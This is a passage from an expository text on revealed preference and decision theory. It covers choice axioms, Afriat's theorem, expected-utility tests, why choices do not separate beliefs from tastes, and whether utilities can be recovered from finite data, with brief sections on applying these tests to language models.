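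The best-on-one rule satisfies Chernoff because an act that is best on some utility is still best on that utility in a smaller menu. It satisfies Aizerman because removing acts that are best on no utility leaves the winners unchanged. *Theory Choice_Functions*, a computer-checked treatment in the Archive of Formal Proofs that follows Moulin, proves the converse by constructing the rankings explicitly. Given an act x that the person accepts from some menu M, the observer starts with all the acts and looks at which ones the person accepts. If any of these lie outside M, the observer ranks one such act next, removes it, and repeats with the acts that remain. Once every accepted act lies inside M, Chernoff and Aizerman together imply that these are the same acts the person accepts from M. The observer then ranks x next and completes the ranking by repeatedly adding any act the person accepts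 from those left.

This ranking puts x highest in M and never puts a rejected act at the top of any menu. The observer placed each menu's highest act while all the other acts on the menu were still available, so by Chernoff the person also accepts that act from the menu. The collection of all such rankings therefore reproduces C.

The construction finds the person's original utilities for the flats. To explain why she accepts c from {a, c}, the observer starts with all three flats, from which she accepts a and b. Flat b is outside the menu {a, c}, so the observer ranks it first, then c, then a, which is the order of nearness to work. Explaining why she accepts c from {b, c} in the same way gives a, c, b, the order of quiet. Other steps also produce the rankings a, b, c and b, a, c. Adding these two rankings changes none of her choices, so the choices don't show whether she has two utilities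 or four.

The flat-hunter's choices don't always show which rule she follows either. Any choice function that the undominated rule can produce satisfies Chernoff and Aizerman, so the best-on-one rule can produce it too, though it may need more utilities. If she accepts all three flats, she may be using the undominated rule with two utilities, or the best-on-one rule with a third utility that puts c on top. But if she rejects c only when all three flats are available, the observer can exclude the undominated rule, whatever the utilities.

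Path independence is equivalent to Chernoff and Aizerman together, so it allows the best-on-one rule. A person can therefore satisfy path independence, the usual minimum requirement, even if no single utility or even ranking explains her choices. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) gives a short proof of the equivalence that replaces Aizerman with the requirement that removing rejected options leaves the accepted set unchanged. The two requirements are equivalent when Chernoff holds.

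### When the observer has seen only some menus

Ten acts make 1,013 menus of two or more acts, and a real record contains only a few of them. This makes the conditions above much weaker as tests. For example, an observer can check the Chernoff condition only if the record includes both a menu and a smaller menu drawn from it.

Economists often begin instead with the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who accepts x from a menu that contains y never accepts y from a menu on which she rejects x. *Choice and Market Design* shows that the axiom guarantees a complete and transitive ranking when the record is rich enough, for instance when it includes every menu of two or three acts. A shorter record can satisfy the axiom even when no such ranking fits the choices.

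Take the clerk again, with a fourth act, offering a voucher, and this record:

- from inspect, refund and refuse, she inspects
- from refund and refuse, she refunds
- from refuse and voucher, she refuses

The ranking inspect, refund, refuse, voucher, from best to worst, fits all three choices. If we add a fourth menu, voucher and inspect, and she offers the voucher, no two of her choices contradict each other, so the weak axiom still holds. But a utility would now have to rank inspecting above refunding, refunding above refusing, refusing above the voucher, and the voucher above inspecting, which is impossible.

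In 1966 Marcel Richter found the condition that excludes every such cycle. Write x R y if the person accepts x from some recorded menu that contains y, and x P y if she also rejects y from that menu. Under his congruence axiom, no chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ closes with xₖ P x₁. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains that a record satisfies the axiom exactly when some complete and transitive ranking puts the acts accepted from each recorded menu, and no others, at the top of that menu. The result holds for any set of acts and any collection of menus.

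Any such ranking must respect R and P, so it can't contain the forbidden chain. Conversely, if there is no forbidden chain, the observer can link acts through chains of R and extend the result to a complete ranking, much as Szpilrajn did. Every accepted act then ranks at least as high as the rest of its menu, and strictly above the acts the person rejected from it.

### Afriat's theorem

Richter's theorem requires the observer to know everything the person would accept from a menu. If she takes one act, she may have been just as happy with another. The observer could require only that the act she took has at least as high a value as the others, but then a constant utility fits any record. Afriat's theorem rules out constant utilities by assuming that more is better.

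Afriat wrote about shoppers buying bundles of goods, but the same mathematics covers acts. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) treats a bundle as a payment that depends on the state. Suppose a woman spends tokens on tickets, which she can buy in any fraction. A rain ticket pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and a dry ticket pays a dollar if it doesn't. The act (6, 2) pays $6 if it rains and $2 if it stays dry. Here are two possible records of her purchases on two days.

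| Record | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | She buys (rain, dry) | Cost | Cost of her other day's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, day 1 | 1 | 2 | (6, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| Consistent, day 2 | 2 | 1 | (2, 3) | 7 | 14 |
| Cyclic, day 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 4) | 9 | 6 |
| Cyclic, day 2 | 2 | 1 | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |

If she buys one act when another costs no more, the first must have at least as high a utility. If the other is cheaper, the first must have a higher utility, because she could have bought the cheaper act and spent the remaining tokens on more tickets. In the cyclic record, her choice on the first day implies that (1, 4) has a higher utility than (4, 1), and her choice on the second day implies the reverse. In the consistent record, (6, 2) must have a higher utility than (2, 3), and the second day adds no further constraint because she couldn't afford (6, 2).

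The generalised axiom of revealed preference, usually called GARP, says that these comparisons never form a cycle that includes a strict one. Afriat proved that a finite record satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility fits it. (Concave means that a mixture of two acts has at least the corresponding average of their utilities.) To find one, the observer looks for a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

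uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

Here xₜ is the act she bought on day t, pₜ lists that day's prices, and pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is how much more the act xₛ would have cost that day. The utility of her purchase is uₜ, and λₜ is roughly the utility of one more token. The observer defines the utility of any act x as the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ) across all days t. An act she could have afforded on day t costs no more than xₜ, so its utility can't exceed uₜ, the utility of the act she bought.

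For the consistent record, u₁ = 2, u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy the inequalities. The utility of r rain tickets and d dry tickets is then the smaller of r + 2d − 8 and 2r + d − 7. Her first purchase has utility 2 and her second has utility 0.

The solution is not unique. Raising u₁ to 5 also fits the record perfectly, and gives the smaller of r + 2d − 5 and 2r + d − 7. The first utility gives (3, 3) a value of 1 and (8, 0) a value of 0, but the second gives them 2 and 3, which reverses their order. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, therefore recommends estimating a set of utilities. The calculation is a standard linear programme, with 200 unknowns and about 10,000 inequalities for a record of 100 purchases.

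The result depends on tickets being divisible, as an example from Dziewulski and colleagues shows. A person with 3 tokens buys a single rain ticket for 3 when a dry ticket costs 2, and the next day buys a dry ticket for 3 when a rain ticket costs 2. This violates GARP, but if the shop sells only whole tickets, she may be indifferent between the two, because the token left over from buying the cheaper ticket would have bought her nothing.

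With two states, any violation of GARP shows up as a conflict between two purchases, but with three, longer cycles can occur without any such conflict. The experiment in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses three-dimensional budgets to distinguish incomplete preferences from intransitive ones. Its analysis attributes conflicts between two purchases to incomplete preferences, whereas a person with only longer cycles may have complete but intransitive preferences.

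Afriat's theorem also implies that no finite record of purchases at fixed prices can show that a person's utility isn't concave or isn't continuous, because if any strictly increasing utility fits the record, a continuous and concave one does too. Concavity matters for acts because someone with a concave utility likes to hedge. If she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as much. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, study this liking for mixtures, which they call convexity, in more general menus. They find that convexity can be tested when prices vary with the quantity bought, but that it adds no testable restriction if every mixture of two unaffordable acts is also unaffordable. For menus of that kind, they also prove a version of Richter's theorem, in which the congruence axiom guarantees a ranking that favours mixtures if the accepted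 set from each menu contains all mixtures of its members.

None of this shows that the utility is an expected utility, which requires a stricter test.

### Rankings that have no utility

When there are infinitely many acts, a person can have a complete and transitive ranking that no utility represents. The standard example is a lexicographic ranking, which compares acts on one feature and uses a second only to break ties.

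Suppose the clerk ranks following the returns policy above any amount of cash. If she always knows whether an act follows the policy, a utility still exists. The observer can convert each cash amount m into m/(1 + |m|), which lies between −1 and 1, and add 3 if the act follows the policy. Every act that follows the policy then has a higher value than every act that doesn't.

When she is uncertain whether an act keeps to the policy, there may be no utility that summarises her choices. Suppose she always prefers the act with the higher probability q of keeping to the policy, however small the difference, and compares expected cash only when the probabilities are equal. If a utility v represented this ranking, then for every q it would give an act with expected cash 1 a higher value than an act with expected cash 0. The gaps between these two values can't overlap for different q, because every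 act with a higher q has a higher value. Each gap contains a fraction, so each q would have a different fraction. But all fractions can be put in a single numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain all the numbers between 0 and 1, so v can't exist.

Savage's postulates exclude this clerk because they require a bad outcome to stop mattering once it is improbable enough. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a complete and transitive ranking of acts described by lists of numbers has a utility if it is also continuous. Continuity roughly means that very small changes to two acts don't reverse a strict preference between them. Benavoli and colleagues keep lexicographic rankings and replace the single utility with a list of utilities that a machine compares in order, because they want the machine to put an instruction to shut down ahead of any gain on its task.

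An observer with a finite record can't detect the problem, because any finite set of acts from a lexicographic ranking has a utility. A ticket buyer might care first about how much money she gets if it rains (r), and consider how much she gets if it stays dry (d) only to break ties. She then spends everything on rain tickets. If rain tickets have never cost more than twice as much as dry ones, the utility 3r + d fits all her purchases. It predicts that she will switch to dry tickets once rain tickets cost more than three times as much, but she won't. The utility r predicts her purchases at any prices. But it gives (3, 0) and (3, 1) the same value, so it doesn't predict that she would choose (3, 1) if offered just those two.

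## Why choices do not fix beliefs and tastes separately

An observer who has found a utility v that fits a person's choices may also want to know what she believes and what she values. Assuming she maximises expected utility, the observer could try to split v into her probabilities p and her taste u. Sometimes no such split exists, because the choices fit a utility over acts but not an expected utility. When one split exists, infinitely many others also exist.

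### Testing for expected utility

Suppose the woman who buys rain tickets and dry tickets makes the purchases below, and her beliefs about the weather are the same on both days.

| Day | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | She buys (rain, dry) | Cost | Cost of her other day's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | (4, 6) | 16 | 4 |

She could not afford (4, 6) on the first day, so her choices contain no cycle, and by Afriat's theorem some concave utility over acts fits them. But no expected utility with a concave taste fits them. On the first day she buys more rain tickets than dry ones, although they cost twice as much. Moving a little money from rain tickets to dry tickets would gain her two dollars in dry weather for every dollar she lost in rain. She has less money in dry weather, so a dollar is worth at least as much to her there. Since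 she doesn't do this, she must think rain at least twice as probable as dry weather. By the same reasoning, on the second day she must think dry weather at least twice as probable as rain.

Echenique describes the general test, which he and Kota Saito published in 2015. The observer lists pairs of payments from the record, with the larger payment first in each pair. Each state must appear in first place as often as in second place, and so must each day. For each pair, the observer divides the price of the first payment's ticket by the price of the second's. The axiom is that the product of these ratios does not exceed 1 for any such list. For the ticket buyer, one such list pairs $2 in rain with $1 in dry weather on the first day, and $6 in dry weather with $4 in rain on the second. Each price ratio is 2, so the product is 4 and the buyer's choices violate the axiom.

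The axiom works because someone who maximises expected utility buys tickets until one more token would add the same expected utility whichever ticket it bought. Within a day, the price of a ticket for state s is then proportional to p(s)u′(x(s)), where u′ is the utility of one more dollar. When the observer multiplies the price ratios, the probabilities cancel because each state appears as often in the numerators as in the denominators, and the daily constants of proportionality cancel too. None of the remaining ratios of u′ exceeds 1, because with a concave taste an extra dollar is worth no more to someone who already has more. Echenique and Saito proved that, conversely, any record that satisfies the axiom fits some probabilities and some concave taste.

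A single purchase always passes the test, because the observer can explain a preference for the more expensive ticket by supposing that the buyer thinks its state is more likely. The test can also reject someone who maximises expected utility but enjoys risk. Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou have a version that doesn't require concavity and only checks whether a suitable utility exists for the payments in the record. The ticket buyer fails that version too. On the first day, she could have swapped her two payments and bought (1, 2) for 4 tokens instead of 5, so she must think rain is more likely than dry weather. On the second day, swapping to (6, 4) would have saved her 2 tokens, so she must think dry weather is more likely than rain.

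### Applying the test to language models

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this test on language models, along with Afriat's test and Bruno de Finetti's theorem on when stated probabilities are consistent. An experimenter would give a model a fixed role, such as an investor, offer it tickets at many prices and check its choices against the axiom. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right answers, and a model can supply a far longer record of choices than a human subject. If rewording a problem changes the model's answer, any resulting violation counts against the model.

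Andrews measures how badly a record fails by ignoring pairs of payments that are close together. For a number e between 0 and 1, a pair counts only if e times the first payment is larger than the second. E is the largest e at which the record passes, and the penalty is 1 − E. The ticket buyer's record passes when e is 2/3, because two thirds of $6 is no more than $4, so her penalty is 1/3. A developer could report the penalty as a score or train a model to reduce it.

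In August 2026 Andrews knew of no one who had run the Echenique–Saito test on a language model, but there is evidence from related tests. In a 2023 experiment that Andrews cites, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's choices from budgets came very close to satisfying GARP, closer than people's choices in comparable experiments, although the budgets had only two goods. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for lotteries and found widespread violations, but fewer when models reasoned at greater length. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes a model answer with a single token (a word or part of one) and records the score it computes for each option, which nobody can do with people. One question therefore shows how strongly the model favours an option as well as which one it picks.

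*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that results of this kind vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends using them to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility. Expected utility is also a strict standard, because it excludes ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown probabilities that some people consider reasonable. Andrews stresses that a model could meet this standard with terrible beliefs and tastes. Meeting it also wouldn't show us what those beliefs and tastes were.

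### Many beliefs fit the same choices

Suppose a person's choices fit expected utility with probabilities p = (0.5, 0.5) over two states and the taste u = x for x dollars in either state. A second observer thinks that her probabilities are p′ = (0.8, 0.2) and that her taste u′ is 0.625x in the first state and 2.5x in the second.

| Probability × utility of x dollars | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
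| First observer | 0.5 × x = 0.5x | 0.5 × x = 0.5x |
| Second observer | 0.8 × 0.625x = 0.5x | 0.2 × 2.5x = 0.5x |

The two observers calculate the same expected utility for every act, so they predict the same choice from every menu. This is because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state. The second observer could have started with any p′ that gives each state a positive probability, and then set

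u′(s, x) = p(s)u(s, x) / p′(s).

An observer could even say that everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates considers all states equally probable, and that people differ only in their tastes (Baccelli, 2021, *Expected Utility in 3D*).

The second observer's account satisfies the two Savage postulates that seem to rule it out. One requires the person to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and under u′, too, more money is better in both states. The other requires that the state she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. She is indifferent between betting on the two states for any prize, and the second observer predicts this too, because the lower probability of state 2 exactly offsets the higher value of money there. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) therefore distinguishes between state-independent preferences, which an observer can check from choices, and state-independent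 utilities, which an observer can't.

Watching the person learn something doesn't help separate her beliefs from her tastes. Suppose she hears evidence that is three times as likely in state 1 as in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the first observer's odds on state 1 go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the second observer's go from 4:1 to 12:1. On both accounts, a dollar in state 1 now adds three times as much to her expected utility as a dollar in state 2, so the observers still predict the same choices.

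### When the difference matters

All these pairs of beliefs and tastes predict the same choices between acts, so some early theorists thought the problem harmless. It becomes serious when someone wants to keep a person's taste but replace her beliefs. For example, an adviser with better information might put the probabilities at (0.6, 0.4) and have to choose for her between (3, 0), which pays $3 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and (0, 2), which pays $2 in state 2 only.

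| Her taste | Value of (3, 0) | Value of (0, 2) | He picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | (3, 0) |
| u′ | 0.6 × 0.625 × 3 = 1.125 | 0.4 × 2.5 × 2 = 2 | (0, 2) |

If she chose for herself, she would take (3, 0) under either account, so he cannot tell from any record of her choices which act is better for her.

In other cases we want to know the beliefs themselves. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of an investor who wants to know what a property expert really thinks will happen to house prices, not whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly, a researcher who has Democrats and Republicans bet on an election may find that each group bets on its own candidate. This could be because the groups disagree about who will win, or because money is worth more to each group if its own side wins.

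### Assuming that taste does not depend on the state

If the observer assumes that u is the same function of money in both states, only p = (0.5, 0.5) fits. Savage's theorem gets its unique probabilities from this assumption. The assumption leaves at most one possible p, but the observer cannot confirm from the choices that this p is right.

Tsakas illustrates this with a woman whose husband is paralysed by an illness from which he may recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. Buying it loses her $10,000 if he recovers and gains her $90,000 if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think recovery is nine times as probable as continued paralysis, so her probability of recovery is 0.9. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If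 a dollar is worth six times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a probability of only 0.6.

Robert Aumann raised a case like this in letters to Savage. Savage agreed that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Whether a taste is state-independent also depends on how the observer measures outcomes. Suppose a dollar exchanges for 0.625 units of a foreign currency in state 1 and 2.5 units in state 2, and an observer who measures payments in dollars finds a state-independent taste and probabilities of (0.5, 0.5). An observer who measures the same payments in the foreign currency also finds a state-independent taste, but probabilities of (0.8, 0.2). Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 with an example using dollars and yen. Baccelli quotes their conclusion that state-independent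 utility "cannot be explicated in the language of bets", and adds that stricter versions of Savage's postulates wouldn't solve the problem.

For some people, including the ticket buyer, no state-independent taste fits. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally probable. Suppose also that in rain her first three dollars are worth 2 units of utility each and every further dollar 0.5, while in dry weather every dollar is worth 1. Both of her purchases then give her the highest expected utility she could afford. Echenique and Saito have a version of their test that allows for state-dependent tastes. A person's beliefs are equally undetermined whether or not a state-independent taste fits, but Tsakas observes that researchers tend to overlook the problem when one does fit, whereas cases like the ticket buyer's make it obvious.

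Baccelli notes that choices reveal more about a person's tastes than about her beliefs. Multiplying her utilities in one state by a positive number preserves the order of the outcomes there and the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities, so her choices still show how averse to risk she is in that state. But they don't show how much a dollar in one state is worth to her compared with a dollar in another.

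### States that make no difference

Choices don't even settle which states a person considers possible. A state is null for her if she is indifferent between any two acts whose outcomes differ only in that state. She may give it probability zero, or she may give it a high probability and not care what she gets in it. *On rereading Savage* (2021) gives the example of someone who doesn't care what happens to his wealth after he dies. All life-threatening events are null for him, even if he thinks about them every day.

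In Savage's theory every single state is null. His postulates require that the person can divide the states into events that are each less probable than any positive number we name. Any one state lies inside one of these events, so its probability is smaller than every positive number, which makes it zero. Improving an act in that state alone does nothing to its expected utility. (The clerk's "item defective" is not a single state in this sense. It is an event that contains many finer states, which is how it can have a probability of 0.7.)

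The online essay *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* shows that Savage's person can be indifferent between two acts even when one is better in every state. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the better act's outcome in state n has 1/n more utility. The first thousand states together have probability zero, and in every later state the gain is less than 1/1000, so the expected gain is below 1/1000. The same argument works with any finite number in place of a thousand, so the expected gain is zero and the person is indifferent.

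This can happen because Savage counts every set of states as an event and allows states that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on to have probability zero each but probability one together. Standard probability theory allows this only when there are too many states to number, so a theory that follows it rules out the example. Peter Wakker and Maxwell Stinchcombe had found similar failures in the 1990s. The essay's theorem covers every probability that Savage's postulates allow, though for uncountably many states it needs an extra axiom of set theory. An observer who fits an expected utility to choices among a few real acts is unlikely to meet the infinite case. But improving an act's outcomes on any event that is null for the person does not affect her choices.

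### What else an observer could watch

To separate beliefs from tastes, the observer needs data other than ordinary choices between acts. In 1961, Jacques Drèze suggested watching people who can influence which state occurs. Suppose the person the two observers are watching will receive $1 in either state, and can move a probability of 0.1 from state 1 to state 2. The first observer predicts that she won't bother, while the second predicts that she will give something up to do it, because it raises her expected utility by 0.1 × (2.5 − 0.625), or about 0.19.

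She may also prefer state 2 for reasons unrelated to money, such as wanting a relative to recover. Adding a constant to her utility in one state doesn't affect her choices between ordinary acts, but it affects how hard she will work to bring that state about. The observer therefore has to see how her effort changes with the payments. The method also can't be used for facts that are already settled, such as whether a returned item was defective when the shop sold it. Effort itself also reduces her utility. Baccelli shows that if both probabilities and tastes may vary with the act, the two kinds of variation can cancel out, so again many accounts fit the same choices.

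Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 using choices under hypothetical probabilities. The observer could ask whether the person would choose (3, 0) or (0, 2) if the probabilities were (0.6, 0.4). The adviser faces this same question, and he can learn from a truthful answer which taste to use. But the person has to imagine holding beliefs she doesn't hold, and the observer can't check her answer against anything she does. Karni later proposed a method that uses ordinary bets. Its estimate of the person's probabilities gets closer as the stakes grow, so the bets have to be either extremely expensive or hypothetical. Jay Lu's 2019 method uses how often a person chooses each act when she has different information, and it may need many choices.

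Tsakas's own method adds a second uncertain fact, called the proxy, which matters to the person only because of its connection with the first. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial, and his wife knows he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. She cares whether he recovers, but for a given state of health she doesn't care which treatment he had.

1. The observer offers her bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers. Every payment then arrives in the same state of health, so the value of money in that state drops out. Suppose the bets show that, if he recovers, she gives the placebo a probability of 0.4.
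2. Similar bets that count only if he stays paralysed show that she then gives the placebo a probability of 0.8.
3. Let R be her overall probability that he recovers. Her probability for the placebo is 0.5, so 0.4R + 0.8(1 − R) = 0.5, and R = 0.75.
4. Her probability that he recovers if he had the placebo is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 0.6. That is also her probability of recovery without any trial.

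The observer can now return to the insurance and work out that a dollar is worth six times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. From her bets on recovery alone, the observer would have concluded that she gives his recovery a probability of 0.9.

The method still assumes that the wife has no stake in the treatment itself, and nobody can test that assumption with ordinary choices. The method would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. It also gives no answer if the wife thinks the drug does nothing, because both of her conditional probabilities are then 0.5. But the observer picks the proxy after learning what the person cares about, so she can look for one that makes the assumption plausible. If there is no trial, the observer could tell the wife that a doctor predicts recovery, but that there is an even chance the doctor is a charlatan who guesses. This version also works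 for facts that are already settled.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) describes a simpler test that shows whether a reported belief is too high or too low, but not by how much. An experimenter offers a Democrat a chance of a prize for accurately reporting the probability that the Democratic candidate will win. The Democrat then chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation. If the prize is worth more to her when her candidate wins, she picks the first toss, since the donation makes a win more likely. She will also have overstated the candidate's chances in her report, because the prize is worth more to her after a win.

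### Asking for the beliefs

Asking for a probability directly is easier, and an experimenter can ask a language model in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't influence the decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether the stated probability could be the belief behind the decision. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease in one conversation and a diagnosis in another. If the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about the patient's condition, the diagnosis should not help predict who is ill among patients with the same stated probability. It did help, so the models' decisions drew on information missing from their stated probabilities. The effect was small for the strongest models.

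The test's only assumption about the model's taste is that it doesn't vary with the details of the case. This is a strength, but a model could therefore pass while misreporting its beliefs. If a model always stated twice the odds it acted on, its statements would contain the same information as those odds, and the stated odds combined with a different taste would explain the same decisions.

A follow-up, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), treats the stated probabilities as the model's beliefs and estimates the utilities that best explain its diagnoses. If a model diagnoses illness whenever it states a probability above 0.2, this approach implies that it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if the model acted on twice the stated odds, a stated probability of 0.2 would correspond to a belief of 1/3,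 and it would be treating a missed illness as only twice as bad. The experiments covered four medical tasks, included versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, and also let models defer the decision. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with the estimated utilities, but all of the models struggled to describe those utilities when asked, or to adopt different ones when instructed.

### Separating them with a realistic amount of data

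Even when an observer rightly assumes a state-independent taste, she may need far more choices than she has. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated people who usually choose the act with the highest expected utility. He set the utilities of the worst and best of three outcomes at 0 and 1, then estimated the middle outcome's utility, the person's beliefs, and how closely the person follows expected utility. From 25 or 50 choices, he could estimate the last of these well. But he learned little about the beliefs or the middle utility, because an act's expected utility barely changes if the person thinks the best outcome slightly less likely and values the middle outcome slightly more.

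An extended version of the model adds choices between lotteries with stated probabilities. Beliefs play no part in these choices, so enough different lotteries identify the utilities. But when Helzner replaced 25 of 50 ordinary choices with lottery choices in 100 simulations, the range that contained the middle utility with 90% probability was only about 0.8% narrower, and the estimates were no more accurate. He had not selected the lotteries to be informative, and suggests that a choice between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or worst would work better.

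Helzner also applied the ordinary-choice model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using about 300 choices in each condition. In one task, the language models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. Their beliefs were described by 64 free parameters, but the 30 claims provided only 29 independent comparisons of expected utility, so no number of further choices among those claims could have determined the beliefs.

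## How much choice data it takes to recover a utility

The people in Helzner's simulations each had a single taste and a single set of beliefs, but he could infer little about either from 50 choices. More choices ought to help, and decision theorists usually support this by proving that a utility is identified, meaning that no other utility would produce the same choices from every menu, apart from harmless changes of scale. But an observer only ever has a finite record of choices. She recovers the utility if the estimates she fits to that record approach the true utility as the record grows. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show in *Recovering Utility* that a utility can be identified without being recoverable in this way.

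### Estimates that fit every choice and still go wrong

Their example works with any expected utility. Suppose there are three prizes, and the person's utilities for them are 0, 0.5 and 1. The observer can choose the scale, so suppose she requires the squares of the three utilities to add up to 1. Many utilities meet this requirement, including these:

| Estimate | Worst prize | Middle prize | Best prize |
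|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.092 | 0.408 | 0.908 |
| 10th | 0.526 | 0.576 | 0.626 |
| 100th | 0.572 | 0.577 | 0.582 |

In every row, the middle prize's utility is halfway between the other two, so every row produces exactly the person's choices. But the gap between the utilities of the best and worst prizes is 1 in the first row, 0.1 in the second and 0.01 in the third. If the observer continues this way, all three utilities approach 0.577. Every estimate is correct, but their limit is the utility of someone who doesn't care which act she gets.

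The observer can avoid this by giving the worst prize a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, which turns every row into 0, 0.5, 1. To do that, she must first know which prizes are worst and best.

A second difficulty remains whatever scale is chosen. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) describes a person who prefers more money to less and chooses between amounts from $0 to $1. The observer offers many pairs of payments but never offers $0. She could then fit a utility that starts at 1 for $0, falls steeply to 0 at some tiny payment, and climbs steadily back to 1 at $1. This utility fits every choice as long as the tiny payment is smaller than any in the record. As the record grows to include smaller payments, she can move the low point closer to $0, and her estimates then approach a ranking in which $0 is as good as any other amount. If her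 payments eventually come arbitrarily close to every amount, the person's true ranking is the only continuous one that fits all the choices, but her estimates from finite records still don't converge to it.

Chambers and colleagues add that, for any true preference and any series of experiments, there are rankings that fit each finite record perfectly but approach complete indifference. For example, a utility can have the right value at every act in the record but swing up and down between those acts, with more swings as the record grows.

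### Money as a known direction of improvement

*Recovering Utility* addresses this by using acts that pay money. The observer can then assume that an act is better if it pays more in every state. This fixes the scale, because the smallest payment gets utility 0 and the largest gets utility 1. It also rules out the swings. Suppose the ticket buyer prefers (5, 3) to (4, 4), with the payment for rain first. Any ranking that fits this choice and favours higher payments must also put (5.1, 3.2) above (3.9, 3.8), because the first pays more than (5, 3) in both states and the second pays less than (4, 4). Each choice settles many others nearby, so the rankings that fit the record can differ less as it grows.

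Chambers and colleagues allow finitely many states, and an act gives a lottery over payments in each state. They assume that the person's ranking is continuous, never puts an act lower because it pays more, and follows expected utility for lotteries that don't depend on the state. They then prove two things:

- If the observer's fitted rankings converge to the person's ranking, the fitted utilities over acts and tastes converge to the person's own. If she maximises expected utility, so do the fitted beliefs.
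- There is a series of experiments, made up only of choices between pairs of acts, for which the fitted rankings do converge.

The first result rests on Ramsey's method of measuring utility with lotteries. If the estimated utility of $40 converged to a wrong number, the estimated rankings would approach one that treats $40 as equal to the wrong lottery between the largest and smallest payments, rather than the person's own ranking. The same argument applies to beliefs if she maximises expected utility, because a bet that gives the largest payment if it rains and the smallest otherwise is as good to her as a lottery whose chance of the largest payment equals her probability of rain. As before, this assumes that money is worth the same to her in every state.

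The observer must offer the person every pair of the acts she uses, and those acts must eventually include some just above and some just below every possible act. She must also find out when the person is indifferent. Chambers and colleagues had shown earlier that if paying more always makes an act strictly better, she can skip this and just record which act the person takes.

### VC dimension

These theorems establish that the estimates converge, but not how fast. The speed depends on how many different patterns of choice the observer's theory allows, which statisticians measure with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, introduce it with a story about a theorist, Alice, and a journal editor, Bob. Alice has a theory of choice and writes a questionnaire in which each question asks a subject to choose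 between two acts. After a subject completes it, Alice reports that her theory fits every answer. Bob worries that she picked questions for which her theory would have fitted any answers.

Suppose her theory is expected utility and her questions are about which $100 bet the subject would rather have:

1. a bet on rain tomorrow, or a bet on dry weather
2. a bet on dry weather, or a bet on snow

Some set of probabilities fits each of the four ways to answer, so no answers could refute Alice's theory. Statisticians say that the theory shatters these questions. If Alice adds a third question, snow or rain, the subject could prefer rain to dry weather, dry weather to snow, and snow to rain, and no probabilities fit those answers. The VC dimension of a theory is the largest number of questions that it can shatter. If the VC dimension is 10, any questionnaire with 11 questions has at least one set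 of answers that would refute the theory.

Basu and Echenique calculate it for three theories. In all of them, the observer already knows the utility of every outcome and has to learn only what the person believes. The second and third theories allow for ambiguity aversion. Under max–min expected utility, a person has a set of probabilities and values each act at its lowest expected utility over that set. If she thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and each dollar is worth 1 unit of utility, then (6, 2) is worth 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.6. Under Choquet expected utility, she gives each event a single weight, but the weights needn't add up to 1. If rain and dry weather each have weight 0.4, then (6, 2) is again worth 3.6, because she is sure of $2 and gives weight 0.4 to the extra $4 from rain.

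| Theory | VC dimension | With 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | at most the number of states | at most 10 |
| Choquet expected utility | grows exponentially with the number of states | more than 250 |
| Max–min, two states | 2 | – |
| Max–min, three or more states | infinite | infinite |

With 20 states, the figure for Choquet expected utility is more than 180,000. All of these figures would be higher if the observer also had to learn the person's taste.

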